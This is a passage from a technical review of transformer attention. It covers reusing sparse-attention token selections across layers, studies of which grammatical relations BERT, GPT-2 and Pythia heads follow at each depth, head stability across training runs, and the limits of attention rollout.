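In Bai and colleagues' IndexCache, every layer is either full or shared. A full layer runs its indexer to select 2,048 tokens. A shared layer has no indexer and reuses the selection from the nearest full layer before it. The first layer is always full because it has no earlier selection to reuse.

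They tested this on their 47-layer model without retraining it, using five long-text benchmarks and four of general knowledge and reasoning. They first spaced the full layers evenly, then chose them with a search that started with every layer full. At each step, the search tried turning each remaining full layer into a shared one, measured the model's prediction loss on a fixed set of texts, and kept the change that gave the lowest loss.

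| Share of indexers kept | Long texts, even spacing | Long texts, chosen by loss | Reasoning, even spacing | Reasoning, chosen by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| Half | 47.4 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| A quarter | 43.0 | 49.9 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| An eighth | 35.3 | 46.1 | 70.0 | 73.7 |

When only a quarter of the indexers were kept, the choice of which layers kept them changed scores on long texts by almost seven points. The search found about 20 layers whose indexers could be removed with little effect on performance. After 35 had been removed, each further removal made performance considerably worse. The ranking of layers was much the same across different sets of texts, so it seems to be a property of the model. Bai and colleagues found the most sensitive layers in the early part of the network and at the transitions between blocks of similar layers.

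Performance fell more on long texts than on reasoning. With evenly spaced indexers in a quarter of the layers, the score on GraphWalks, which tests tracing connections through a large graph, fell from 49.6 to 37.2. The score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, stayed at about 91. When Mu and colleagues copied whole maps, maths was among the first abilities to fail. The two studies used different models and tests, but their results are what we would expect if reasoning depends more on how a layer weighs the available tokens than on which layer selected them.

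The search also worked for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters. The original model scored 78.4 on long texts. With a quarter of its indexers, it scored 78.0 when the search chose the full layers and 72.7 when they were evenly spaced.

### Training one indexer for several layers

Bai and colleagues then trained a version of the 47-layer model with sharing already in place. Each remaining indexer learned to predict the attention of all the layers it served. The long-text score was 50.6 with a quarter of the indexers, evenly spaced, and 51.6 with half of them, compared with 51.0 for a model trained the same way with all of them.

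JSD has an exact role in this training. Suppose an indexer serves two layers whose attention rows are P and Q, and let R be the distribution that the indexer predicts. With M as the average of P and Q, the training loss is

½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R) = KL(M ‖ R) + JSD(P, Q)

Training can reduce the first term on the right to 0 by making R equal to M, but changing the indexer can't reduce the second term, the JSD between the two layers. That part of the loss therefore remains even with a perfect shared indexer. Bai and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers, training on all their rows changes the indexer exactly as training on the average row would.

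A low JSD thus makes it easier for one indexer to predict the attention of two layers, but it doesn't guarantee that the indexer will select the right tokens. The selection depends only on which tokens rank highest, and the loss doesn't measure how much each of them affects the model's output.

With half of the indexers, the long-text score was 51.6 when each indexer learned from its whole group of layers and 49.8 when it learned only from its own layer. The pattern chosen by loss, which had helped so much in the finished model, no longer helped and scored 50.6. Bai and colleagues conclude that the shared layers adapt to the selections they receive, so it matters less which layers keep an indexer.

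Zan and colleagues also found that reusing selections without special training substantially reduced quality, and they too trained each indexer for its whole group. Sharing preserved quality for groups of up to two layers, whereas Bai and colleagues' model did nearly as well with groups of about four. Depth may be one reason, since four layers make up 14% of LongCat-Flash-Lite's 28 attention layers but only 9% of the 47-layer model. Neighbouring layers in LongCat-Flash-Lite also have fewer selected tokens in common.

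Developers already use this kind of sharing in large models. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses Zan and colleagues' method. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a mode in which a layer reuses the latest selection.

### Why similarity is a poor guide to substitution

Before settling on the search by loss, Bai and colleagues tried to choose the full layers by similarity. For each pair of layers, they gave the upper layer the lower one's selection and measured the cosine similarity between its new and original attention outputs. They then calculated which arrangement of full and shared layers had the highest total similarity.

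The arrangement chosen by similarity was no better than even spacing. With half of the indexers, it averaged 49.8 on three long-text benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for even spacing. The pattern chosen by loss averaged 54.0, the same as the original model, so good arrangements existed but choosing by similarity did not find them.

They explain that similarity is a local measure. It compares one layer's output with and without the reused selection, while every layer below it works normally. In the actual model, several layers reuse selections at once, and each passes its errors on to the next.

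A small error in an attention map produces only a small error in that layer. If two attention rows have a total variation distance of δ, and no two value vectors are more than a distance D apart, then replacing one row with the other changes the head's output by at most δD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer with two layers and no nonlinear steps, a model that reuses attention can produce nearly the same output if the maps differ little.

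Later layers can enlarge the error introduced by reusing attention. Suppose, for illustration, that each later layer makes the error 10% larger. An error that passes through 30 more layers grows to about 17 times its original size, while one that passes through three grows by about a third. Reuse in an early layer would then affect the answer much more than reuse in a late layer with the same similarity score. If later layers shrank errors instead, reuse in early layers would matter less, so the similarity score alone does not show how much reuse will affect the answer.

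The error may also fall on a token that matters more than its attention weight suggests. A text of 200,000 tokens might mention a door code once, as a single token. If one layer selects that token and the layer it borrows from does not, but their other 2,047 selections are the same, the overlap is 99.95%. If the borrowing layer was the one that copied the code into the residual stream, later layers may have no other access to it, in which case the model can't answer a question about the door code. A selection that replaced 200 unimportant tokens would have a much lower overlap but might do no harm.

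Bai and colleagues found that in their own model, the groups of layers that the search allowed to share a token selection did not fully match the blocks of layers with high overlap, because overlap does not reflect which tokens differ.

Deshmukh and colleagues had more success using the similarity between layers. In Kascade, a few anchor layers compute full attention and select tokens, and the layers above them reuse that selection. The anchors are the layers that best cover the other layers' attention on a set of sample texts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the five anchors are layers 1, 3, 9, 14 and 15, so the last 17 layers all use layer 15's selection.

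On AIME 2024, a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% with full attention and 47.9% with Kascade, when each layer attended to 10% of the tokens. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% with full attention and 70.4% with Kascade. Each model tried the test's 30 problems eight times, so the losses amount to six and eight correct answers out of 240. The Llama-based model's answers were also 29% longer on average with Kascade, perhaps because it needed more steps to reach a solution.

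Kascade's similarity measure addresses some of the weaknesses of Bai and colleagues' measure. It uses the worst-covered position in each sample text instead of the average, so a single bad mismatch isn't averaged out. It also gives more weight to layers whose attention changes the vectors more. Kascade matches each group of heads with its most similar counterpart in the anchor layer. When all heads shared one selection instead, the Llama-based model's AIME score dropped to 41.3%, although its scores on the long-text benchmark LongBench were slightly higher.

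Deshmukh and colleagues did not compare their anchors with evenly spaced ones or with anchors chosen by prediction loss. Their results therefore show that a careful similarity measure can lead to a workable arrangement, but not that this arrangement is better than the alternatives. Keeping 10% of the tokens is also less strict than keeping 2,048 out of 200,000, which is about 1%.

Wang and colleagues compared coverage and accuracy in two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, after making groups of four layers share a selection of tokens without retraining. They measured coverage as the attention the shared selection captured, as a percentage of what the best 2,048 tokens for each head would capture. They measured accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks on long texts. The table gives the results for texts of 128,000 tokens.

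| Model | Method | Attention captured | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Each layer selects | 90.00 | 94.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four layers share a selection | 85.06 | 93.59 |
| GLM-5 | Each layer selects | 94.30 | 96.74 |
| GLM-5 | Four layers share a selection | 91.55 | 90.15 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.9 points of coverage and 0.7 points on RULER, while GLM-5 lost 2.8 points of coverage and 6.6 points on RULER. Judging by coverage alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that GLM-5 tolerates sharing better.

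Coverage losses also grew with text length. At 4,000 tokens, where a selection of 2,048 tokens contains half of the text, sharing reduced coverage by less than half a point in both models. Tests on short texts can therefore understate how much coverage reuse loses on longer ones.

Wang and colleagues' own method, LatentIndex, instead shares one set of compressed indexer keys across the four layers, while each layer has its own queries and selects its own tokens. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GLM-5's coverage from 91.55 to 93.12 and its RULER score from 90.15 to 96.81, about the same as the original model's. GLM-5's layers could share most of the information used to select tokens, but each still had to make its own selection.

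## Which grammatical and semantic relations heads follow at each depth

Reuse experiments test whether a model needs each layer's attention map, but not which relations the map follows. Xiao and colleagues conjectured that maps stay similar because a verb belongs with its subject at every depth. If so, heads that link verbs to subjects should appear in every layer. Since 2019, researchers have searched for such heads by comparing attention maps with parsed sentences and, more recently, by disabling heads to see whether the model still produces the right verb.

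### Scoring a head against a parsed sentence

A dependency parse links every word except the main one to a parent, the word it depends on. Clark and colleagues used parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to score the 144 heads of the smaller BERT. For each word, they checked whether the other word it attended to most was its parent. They also tested the opposite direction, from parent to dependent, and scored each type of relation separately.

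A head can score high because of position alone. The parent of "the" is often the next word, so a head that always attends to the next word would be right for 51.7% of determiners. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

The table applies their baseline rules to "The keys to the cabinet are lost", with "lost" as the main word and "are" as its auxiliary.

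| Word | Parent | Relation | Baseline picks | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | Determiner | Next word: keys | Yes |
| keys | lost | Subject | Next word: to | No |
| to | keys | Preposition | Previous word: keys | Yes |
| the | cabinet | Determiner | Next word: cabinet | Yes |
| cabinet | to | Object of preposition | Two words back: to | Yes |
| are | lost | Auxiliary | Next word: lost | Yes |

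The positional rules find five of the six parents. A head could do better on this sentence only by linking "keys" to "lost", five words away.

The parse attaches both "keys" and "are" to "lost", so it doesn't directly link the subject to the word that agrees with it. A head in which "are" attends to "keys" would not be counted as correct, even though agreement requires that link. Clark and colleagues found a similar mismatch with possessives, where one head consistently attended to the "'s" instead of the noun before it, and they counted this as correct.

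### What single heads find

The next table gives the best BERT head for some of the tested relations. Coreference links a mention such as "them" to an earlier mention of the same thing. Its baseline picks the nearest mention with the same main word.

| Relation | Layer of the best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
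| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive and noun | 7 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Mention and antecedent | 5 | 65 | 52 |

The direct-object head is more than twice as accurate as its positional baseline, but the subject head beats its own by only 13 percentage points. The subject-verb relation, which Xiao and colleagues chose as their example, is one of the common relations that single BERT heads follow least reliably.

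For each of the 14 grammatical relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best-scoring head is one of nine, all in layers 4 to 9 of the 12. One head in layer 4 scores best on four relations in which a word's parent is usually the next word. When a noun modifies another noun, as in "cabinet door", this head does no better than a rule that always picks the next word. But it is twice as accurate as that rule for passive auxiliaries, so it must respond to more than position.

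The coreference head comes close to a simple rule-based system, which scored 69%. The head found the right antecedent for 64% of pronouns and 58% of ordinary nouns. Choosing a mention with the same main word worked for only 40% of the nouns, and Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms.

Even these heads put much of their attention on separators, the tokens that mark the end of each passage in BERT's input. In the head that links objects to verbs, most words that are not nouns attend mainly to the separator. More than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Clark and colleagues also measured how sensitive BERT's predictions were to each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators had very little effect. The separator therefore acts as a sink in the same layers that contain most of the best grammatical heads.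 Because the accuracy scores leave out special tokens, a head can score well on a relation while putting most of its weight on separators.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the 24-layer BERT, counting a link in either direction. The best of its 384 heads reached 86.4% for objects and 60.7% for subjects, compared with about 40% for a position baseline on each. In a BERT with random weights, the best heads reached only 12.9% and 16.8%, so BERT learns these links in training. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but trained for longer on more data, reached only 69.3% for objects and 50.2% for subjects, so longer training does not necessarily bring single heads closer to a linguist's parse.

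No head in either study could parse whole sentences well. In Clark and colleagues' test, the best BERT head identified the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that links each word to the next one. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree from each head's map by choosing the set of links with the highest total weight. Although they supplied each sentence's correct main word in advance, the best trees were only slightly better than those from a similar positional rule. Further training the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical made little difference.

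### How the pattern changes with depth

A list of the best head for each relation doesn't show how well heads in other layers follow that relation. The best subject head is in layer 8, but layers 7 and 9 might have heads that are almost as good.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found several heads in a translation model that followed the same relation. The model had the same six-layer, eight-head design as the one in which Xiao and colleagues found very similar maps in layers 2 to 6. When they trained it to translate from English to Russian on WMT, a standard translation dataset, its best object head reached 78% accuracy, compared with 41% for guessing by position alone. Its best subject heads reached 45% and 52%, depending on the direction of attention, compared with 35% for position.

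In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects reached 77% accuracy. Subtitles contain many more sentences with "I" and "you", and Voita and colleagues suspect that translating these sentences requires more attention to the subject. If so, how closely a head follows subjects depends partly on the text the model is trained to translate.

They then removed encoder heads while continuing to train the encoder. On WMT, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its original score with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left. On subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with only four left. Four heads can occupy at most four of the six layers, so at least two layers had no self-attention. The model could therefore translate short subtitles almost as well without following relations in every layer.

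Pruning tended to remove heads with identifiable roles last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered all the roles that Voita and colleagues had identified, including attention to neighbouring words and to subjects and objects. When fewer remained, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied whole layers of the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer decoder. Using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, they measured the share of each layer's attention that is between tokens directly linked in the parse. They excluded attention to the first token, which made up 57% of the total.

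The share of attention between grammatically linked tokens was highest in the middle layers, which suggests that layers don't all follow grammatical links equally. But this measure doesn't always distinguish grammar from position. The head with the highest share, 42%, is in the fifth layer and attends almost entirely to the previous token. Neighbouring tokens in this corpus have a direct grammatical link 42% of the time, so the head gets its score from position alone.

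Vig and Belinkov also found that attention to determiners and auxiliaries was more common in lower layers, and attention to subjects was more common in deeper ones. Attention reached farthest back in the deepest layers. In BERT, by contrast, the best determiner head is in layer 8, and one of the best auxiliary heads is in layer 4. The two measurements differ, since attention to a determiner can come from any word, but the results give no reason to expect relations to appear in the same order in every model.

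### What the residual stream holds

Another way to study depth is to look for grammar in the vectors of the residual stream. *Derivational Probing* (2025) trained a linear map for each layer of BERT, so that the distance between two words' mapped vectors approximated the number of links between them in the parse. It then tested how much each additional layer improved the recovered parse:

expected layer = Σ (layer number × gain at that layer) / Σ gain

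If layer 2 added 20 points of accuracy and layer 5 added 10, the expected layer would be (2 × 20 + 5 × 10) / 30, or 3.

In BERT, the expected layer was lower for links within a phrase than for links between the main verb and its direct dependents. In the example sentence, BERT would therefore connect the words in "the keys to the cabinet" before linking "keys" to "lost". Even when the final layers held the correct parse, success on agreement tests depended on which layers had formed the main verb's links. However, that comparison rests on few failures, because the smaller BERT made only 16 errors in 1,000 agreement tests.

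Some information about a relation remains available for many layers after it forms. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) applies a similar method to 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It compares sentences such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" In all three, the parse links the subject of "eat" directly to the verb, so the distance between them in the parse is 1.

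Yet the models' vectors for subject and verb were closer together in "he ate" than in "him eat", and farther apart in "him to eat". Both effects appeared in most layers of every model. The extra word "to" might explain the larger distance, but not the smaller one, since "he ate" and "him eat" each consist of two adjacent words. Both distances differed from that in "him eat" by only about 5% to 20%.

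Chen and Chin did not measure attention or test whether the models use these distances to choose words, so their results support only a weaker version of the conjecture. Information that depends on how a subject relates to its verb can persist through most layers, but the residual stream may carry it forward without every layer attending to the subject again.

### Heads that affect the verb

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the conjecture, using almost the same sentence as the example. It compares the probabilities that language models assign to "is" and "are" as the next word after openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The main model, Pythia-1B, has 16 layers with eight heads each.

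For each of its 128 heads, they measured what happened to the verb when they changed the head's output at the last word of the opening, here "cabinet". Normally, the log ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs was 3.48 on average, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely. When they replaced the output of one head in the fourteenth layer with its average over many sentences, the log ratio fell to 1.15, or about 3 to 1. When they used the output from the matching sentence with the other number, it became −1.25, and the wrong verb was about 3.5 times as likely. From these values, they calculated how necessary and how sufficient the head was:

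necessity = (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 68%

So this one head carries most of the information that determines the verb. A head in the last layer provides a weaker second route, and the others contribute negligibly. Yao and colleagues also tested ten separately trained versions of the smaller Pythia-410M. In all ten, a small set of heads, mostly in late layers, carried the subject's number.

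Before the head moves this information, feed-forward networks process it at the subject's position. These networks and the residual stream carry it up through the layers, and attention contributes little. Later feed-forward networks use it at "cabinet" to favour "is" or "are". Yao and colleagues could reproduce most of the process with the one head and 18 neurons, which were also important for sentences with relative clauses and for natural text from Wikipedia.

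Pythia-1B depends on the relation between verb and subject, but mainly one late layer transfers the information, which is close to the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues expected. The experiment doesn't rule out attention to "keys" in other layers, because it measured the effect of each head's whole output, not its attention weights. If other heads do attend to the subject, they have little effect on the verb.

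Heads that matter for agreement can also put most of their attention on tokens other than the subject. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested agreement in 29 languages and five model families, using prompts that named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the matching form. In languages where the verb changes with its subject, the 20 heads with the largest effects put an average of 29% of their attention on the pronoun. In languages such as Chinese, where the verb doesn't change, the average was 18%. The prompts resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary text, so these shares may differ in natural sentences.

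Masking a single attention link is a more direct test. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained four two-layer models with one head per layer on subject-verb agreement. In three of them, blocking the subject-verb link in the second layer lowered accuracy from more than 99% to about 50%, the same as guessing. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, so blocking the link only in the second was not enough. Models with the same design can therefore process the same relation at different depths.

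Semantic relations also seem to depend on particular heads. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes two heads in layer 23 of a language model that attend to the possible referents of the next pronoun. Choosing "they" also involves a head in layer 17, which helps supply the information that two people mentioned separately can form a plural. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), removing a small set of heads that copy whole concepts greatly reduced the models' accuracy at using the right pronoun for a person, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

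Some grammatical tasks have no such bottleneck. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, studied transformations such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They disabled the heads and feed-forward networks of an 8-billion-parameter model one at a time and measured how much less likely the correct next word became. Many heads contributed, but none was essential. Feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%.

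Feed-forward networks can use information about an earlier word such as "keys" only after attention has moved it to the position they are processing, so these percentages do not mean that grammar is 65% independent of attention. In Pythia-1B, one head and the feed-forward networks around it perform different parts of the same task.

Chen and colleagues also found 38% of the total effect in layers 24 to 32. Those nine layers make up 28% of the network, so the effect is only moderately concentrated there. The correct word became likely only after layer 20, but earlier layers must have contributed, since most of the effect came from layers below 24.

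### The same layer in another training run

A grammatical head in one trained model may not exist in another. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained models with 26 configurations, most of them 50 times each from different random starting weights. The models had 2 to 12 layers and at most 124 million parameters. The researchers compared each head with its closest counterpart in the same layer of each of the other runs, using the cosine similarity between their attention maps.

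In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were usually the least stable, and their heads differed most from one another. Similarity fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Sinks can produce high values on this measure. If two rows both put 0.8 on the first token, which is the sink, and the other 0.2 on different words, their cosine similarity is still 0.94. Short prompts also make heads look more stable because the causal mask fixes more of each map. The figure of 0.70, computed after pairing each head with its closest match, may therefore hide larger differences in how heads attend to content.

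Bali and colleagues' results on stability across training runs give little evidence about whether neighbouring layers of one model have similar maps. Every run could develop an object head in layer 8 and nowhere else, which would make the head stable across runs but not across layers. Conversely, all the layers in one run could follow the previous word while all those in another followed the next word.

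Differences between training runs limit how far the location of a grammatical head generalizes. BERT's best heads for grammar are in layers 4 to 9, and in models of similar depth, heads in the middle layers vary most between runs. Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made the heads of deeper models more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads were. Different sets of heads can evidently lead to similar vectors and similar performance.

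Heads can also change roles during a single training run. Pythia-1B had learned subject-verb agreement after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when two heads in its last layer carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, the head in the fourteenth layer had become the most important, but accuracy stayed high throughout.

### Why similar maps can hide different relations

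The conjecture is wrong for Pythia-1B and unlikely for the other models if it refers to the attention that determines a verb's form. Training tends to produce a few heads that handle a relation at certain depths, and the residual stream can preserve the information they move. It is less clear whether weaker subject-verb attention occurs in every layer, because the parsing studies either report only the best head for each relation or combine all relations.

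Two explanations could reconcile these results with similar maps. The maps might be similar because many heads follow the same relations, with only the strongest appearing in the lists of best heads. Voita and colleagues found several heads for one relation, which lends this some support. Alternatively, attention to sinks and nearby words might account for most of the similarity, with a few specialized heads adding differences too small to affect the average.

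The arithmetic of averaging makes the second explanation easy to believe. Suppose that one layer of LLaMA3-8B has a head in which verbs attend to their subjects, while the matching head in the next layer attends to entirely different words. If the other 31 heads have identical maps in both layers, joint convexity limits the JSD between the layers' average rows to

ln 2 / 32 = 0.022

This holds even in the verb's own row. Two layers could therefore meet Mu and colleagues' threshold of 0.05 for highly similar attention even if only one of them has a subject head. Averaging over all the words in a text would make the difference even smaller.

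Attention sinks and position explain most of the similarity between layers better than grammar does, given how much attention goes to sinks and nearby words in BERT, GPT-2 and larger models. But some of the attention to nearby words also follows grammatical relations. A head that always attends to the previous word will often link a noun to its adjective, or a preposition to the word it depends on, and later layers may use the information it copies.

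None of these studies uses JSD to compare layers on only the attention between words in a known relation, as the conjecture requires. For subjects and verbs, researchers could use a parsed corpus and reduce each verb's row of the attention map to two numbers, the weight on its subject and the weight on everything else. If the subject received 0.30 in one layer and 0.02 in the next, the JSD between (0.30, 0.70) and (0.02, 0.98) would be 0.085.

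Such a test should match heads one to one, because a layer average could hide the subject head again. It should also compare the subject with another word at the same distance from the verb, to separate grammar from position. In a decoder, the test would also need to include the attention row for the word before the verb, where the model predicts the verb's form.

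## Why the same map can do different work at different depths

Two layers with identical attention maps could still compute different things. Each head applies its own value and output matrices to representations that depend on the layers below. The map contains neither the matrices nor the representations, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between layers' maps doesn't measure differences in either.

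### One map in four layers

Suppose every layer of a small model keeps half of each position's vector and takes the other half from the position before it. In every layer, each token attends entirely to the previous token, so the JSD between any two layers is 0. The table shows, layer by layer, what share of the vector at "are" comes from each word in "The keys to the cabinet are lost".

| After layer | are | cabinet | the | to | keys |
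|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

In each layer, information either stays where it is or moves one position forward, so there are 16 possible paths through four layers. Six of them move forward exactly twice, which is why 6/16 of the final vector comes from "the", two words back.

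The first layer brings information about "cabinet" to the verb. The fourth layer has the same map, but it brings information about "keys", which reached the position of "cabinet" in the third layer. The verb's position now holds information about its subject, but a search of the maps for a head that links verbs to subjects would find nothing, because no map in the model has any weight between the two words.

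Trained models also mix information from different words heavily. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how sensitive each vector in BERT was to small changes in each input word. After the first layer, the word at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens had vectors that were most sensitive to a word at another position.

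Yet a linear map could recover the original word from 93% of the last layer's vectors. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so they can keep information about several words separate instead of averaging it. A column label such as "cabinet" is therefore still partly right in a late layer, but it leaves out most of the information available to a head there.

This also limits what a head can control through its attention weights. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a token determines its direct attention to an earlier word, but not how much information about that word the positions in between already contain. The attention weight applies to the whole vector at a position, so if a head uses only the part about "keys", its value matrix selects that part.

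The same row of an attention map can also represent different words at different layers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found an example in a German-to-English translation model (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). The decoder had just produced "a" and would produce "student" next. At the position of "a", earlier layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", while later layers attended to "Schüler", the German for "student". Across the layers, the position went from representing the word just produced to representing the next one.

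### Attention rollout

The calculation in the table is a simple case of attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced to trace attention back to the input words. They average the heads of each layer into one map A, mix it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream, and multiply the results:

Â⁽ˡ⁾ = ½ A⁽ˡ⁾ + ½ I

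rollout = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ Â⁽²⁾ Â⁽¹⁾

This multiplies the weights along every path from an input word to a final position and adds up the paths.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout on subject-verb agreement, using a six-layer encoder that classified a missing verb as singular or plural. It replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the model's answer. It compared these effects with the attention each word received from the special token that the model used to classify the sentence. The table gives the average rank correlation between the effects and the attention, which is 1 if both rank the words in the same order.

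| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That layer's own attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In layer 1, each position still holds its own word, and the raw attention weights match the words' importance well, but in the middle layers the weights don't match it at all. Rollout makes the upper layers informative again, though its best result is hardly better than the first layer's raw attention. Rollout made little difference on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The correlation with another, gradient-based measure of importance was 0.13 for rollout in the last layer and 0.09 for raw attention.

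The assumption that each layer keeps exactly half of the old vector is a weakness of the small model. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the contributions of the residual stream and layer normalization as well as attention. According to *GlobEnc* (2022), the results showed that models tend to preserve a token's vector more than they mix it with others. If each layer of the small model kept 80% instead of half, the attention maps would be the same, but after four layers "are" would make up 41% of its own vector instead of 6%, and the share of "keys" would fall from 6% to 0.16%.

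Rollout also treats moving information as averaging it. Suppose two tokens attend entirely to each other. Rola (2026) uses this case in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* to show how the residual half can erase a difference between rows. Both rows of Â become (½, ½), so rollout treats the tokens as identical after a single layer. In a real model, the tokens can stay different while each gains information about the other. If they start as (3, 0) and (5, 0), and the head copies the first number of each into the second slot of the other, they become (3, 5) and (5, 3). Rola notes that the calculation leaves out the output matrix, the feed-forward network and normalization.

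Decoders cause a further problem, because the causal mask gives early tokens many more paths to the final position than later tokens have. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) count the paths through a 28-layer model and find 28 from the token just before the final position, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If every weight were equal, rollout would rank the tokens by the number of paths alone.

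Abnar and Zuidema had warned of this bias, and Jin and colleagues found it in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model. Rollout scores correlated at −0.54 to −0.91 with closeness to the answer, so earlier tokens got higher scores. Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word. For the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. When Jin and colleagues replaced tokens and measured how much the answer changed, the effects were almost unrelated to position.

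The paper's own method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best path rather than the sum of all its paths. Its rankings matched those from the replacement experiments much more closely, with a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68. Most of the tasks asked the model to look up a value in a list, such as the letter after "river". The best path from the token that held the answer went straight to the final position in at least 94% of prompts. In the Qwen3 models, that jump usually came in the same layer. On such tasks, the same attention weight on the answer may matter a great deal in one layer and add little in another.

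Rollout also fails in encoders, which have no causal mask. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for six language models, half of them encoders. The weight collected on a few unimportant tokens, and the plots for different sentences were hard to tell apart. Rollout multiplies the maps from successive layers, so an attention sink that appears in all of them becomes more prominent.

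Rollout is more useful for studying position itself. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) uses a version of rollout that lets the residual stream's share vary between layers and includes the effect of the value and output matrices. The paper uses it to study how masks and position encodings favour certain positions, not to identify the words behind a particular answer.

### What a head writes

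The value and output matrices also determine how much an attention weight matters. Kobayashi and colleagues write a head's output as a sum of weighted vectors:

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) f(xⱼ)

A token's contribution can be measured by the length of weight × f(xⱼ) instead of the weight alone, where f(xⱼ) is the vector at position *j* after the value and output matrices have transformed it. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token, whose transformed vector has a length of 0.1, and 0.2 on "keys", whose transformed vector has a length of 2. The contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4, so "keys" contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight. In another layer with the same attention weights but transformed vectors of equal length, the first token would contribute four times as much as "keys".

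On Wikipedia texts, Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT often offsets large attention weights with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. In one head of layer 2, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. So although separators receive a high share of attention in BERT's middle layers, they contribute a much smaller share of the heads' output.

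BERT also seems to discount common words in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency. Two heads could give "the" the same weight but pass on different amounts of it.

Two contributions of the same length can still have opposite effects, because they can point in different directions. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the smallest GPT-2 completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name (here "Mary") a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

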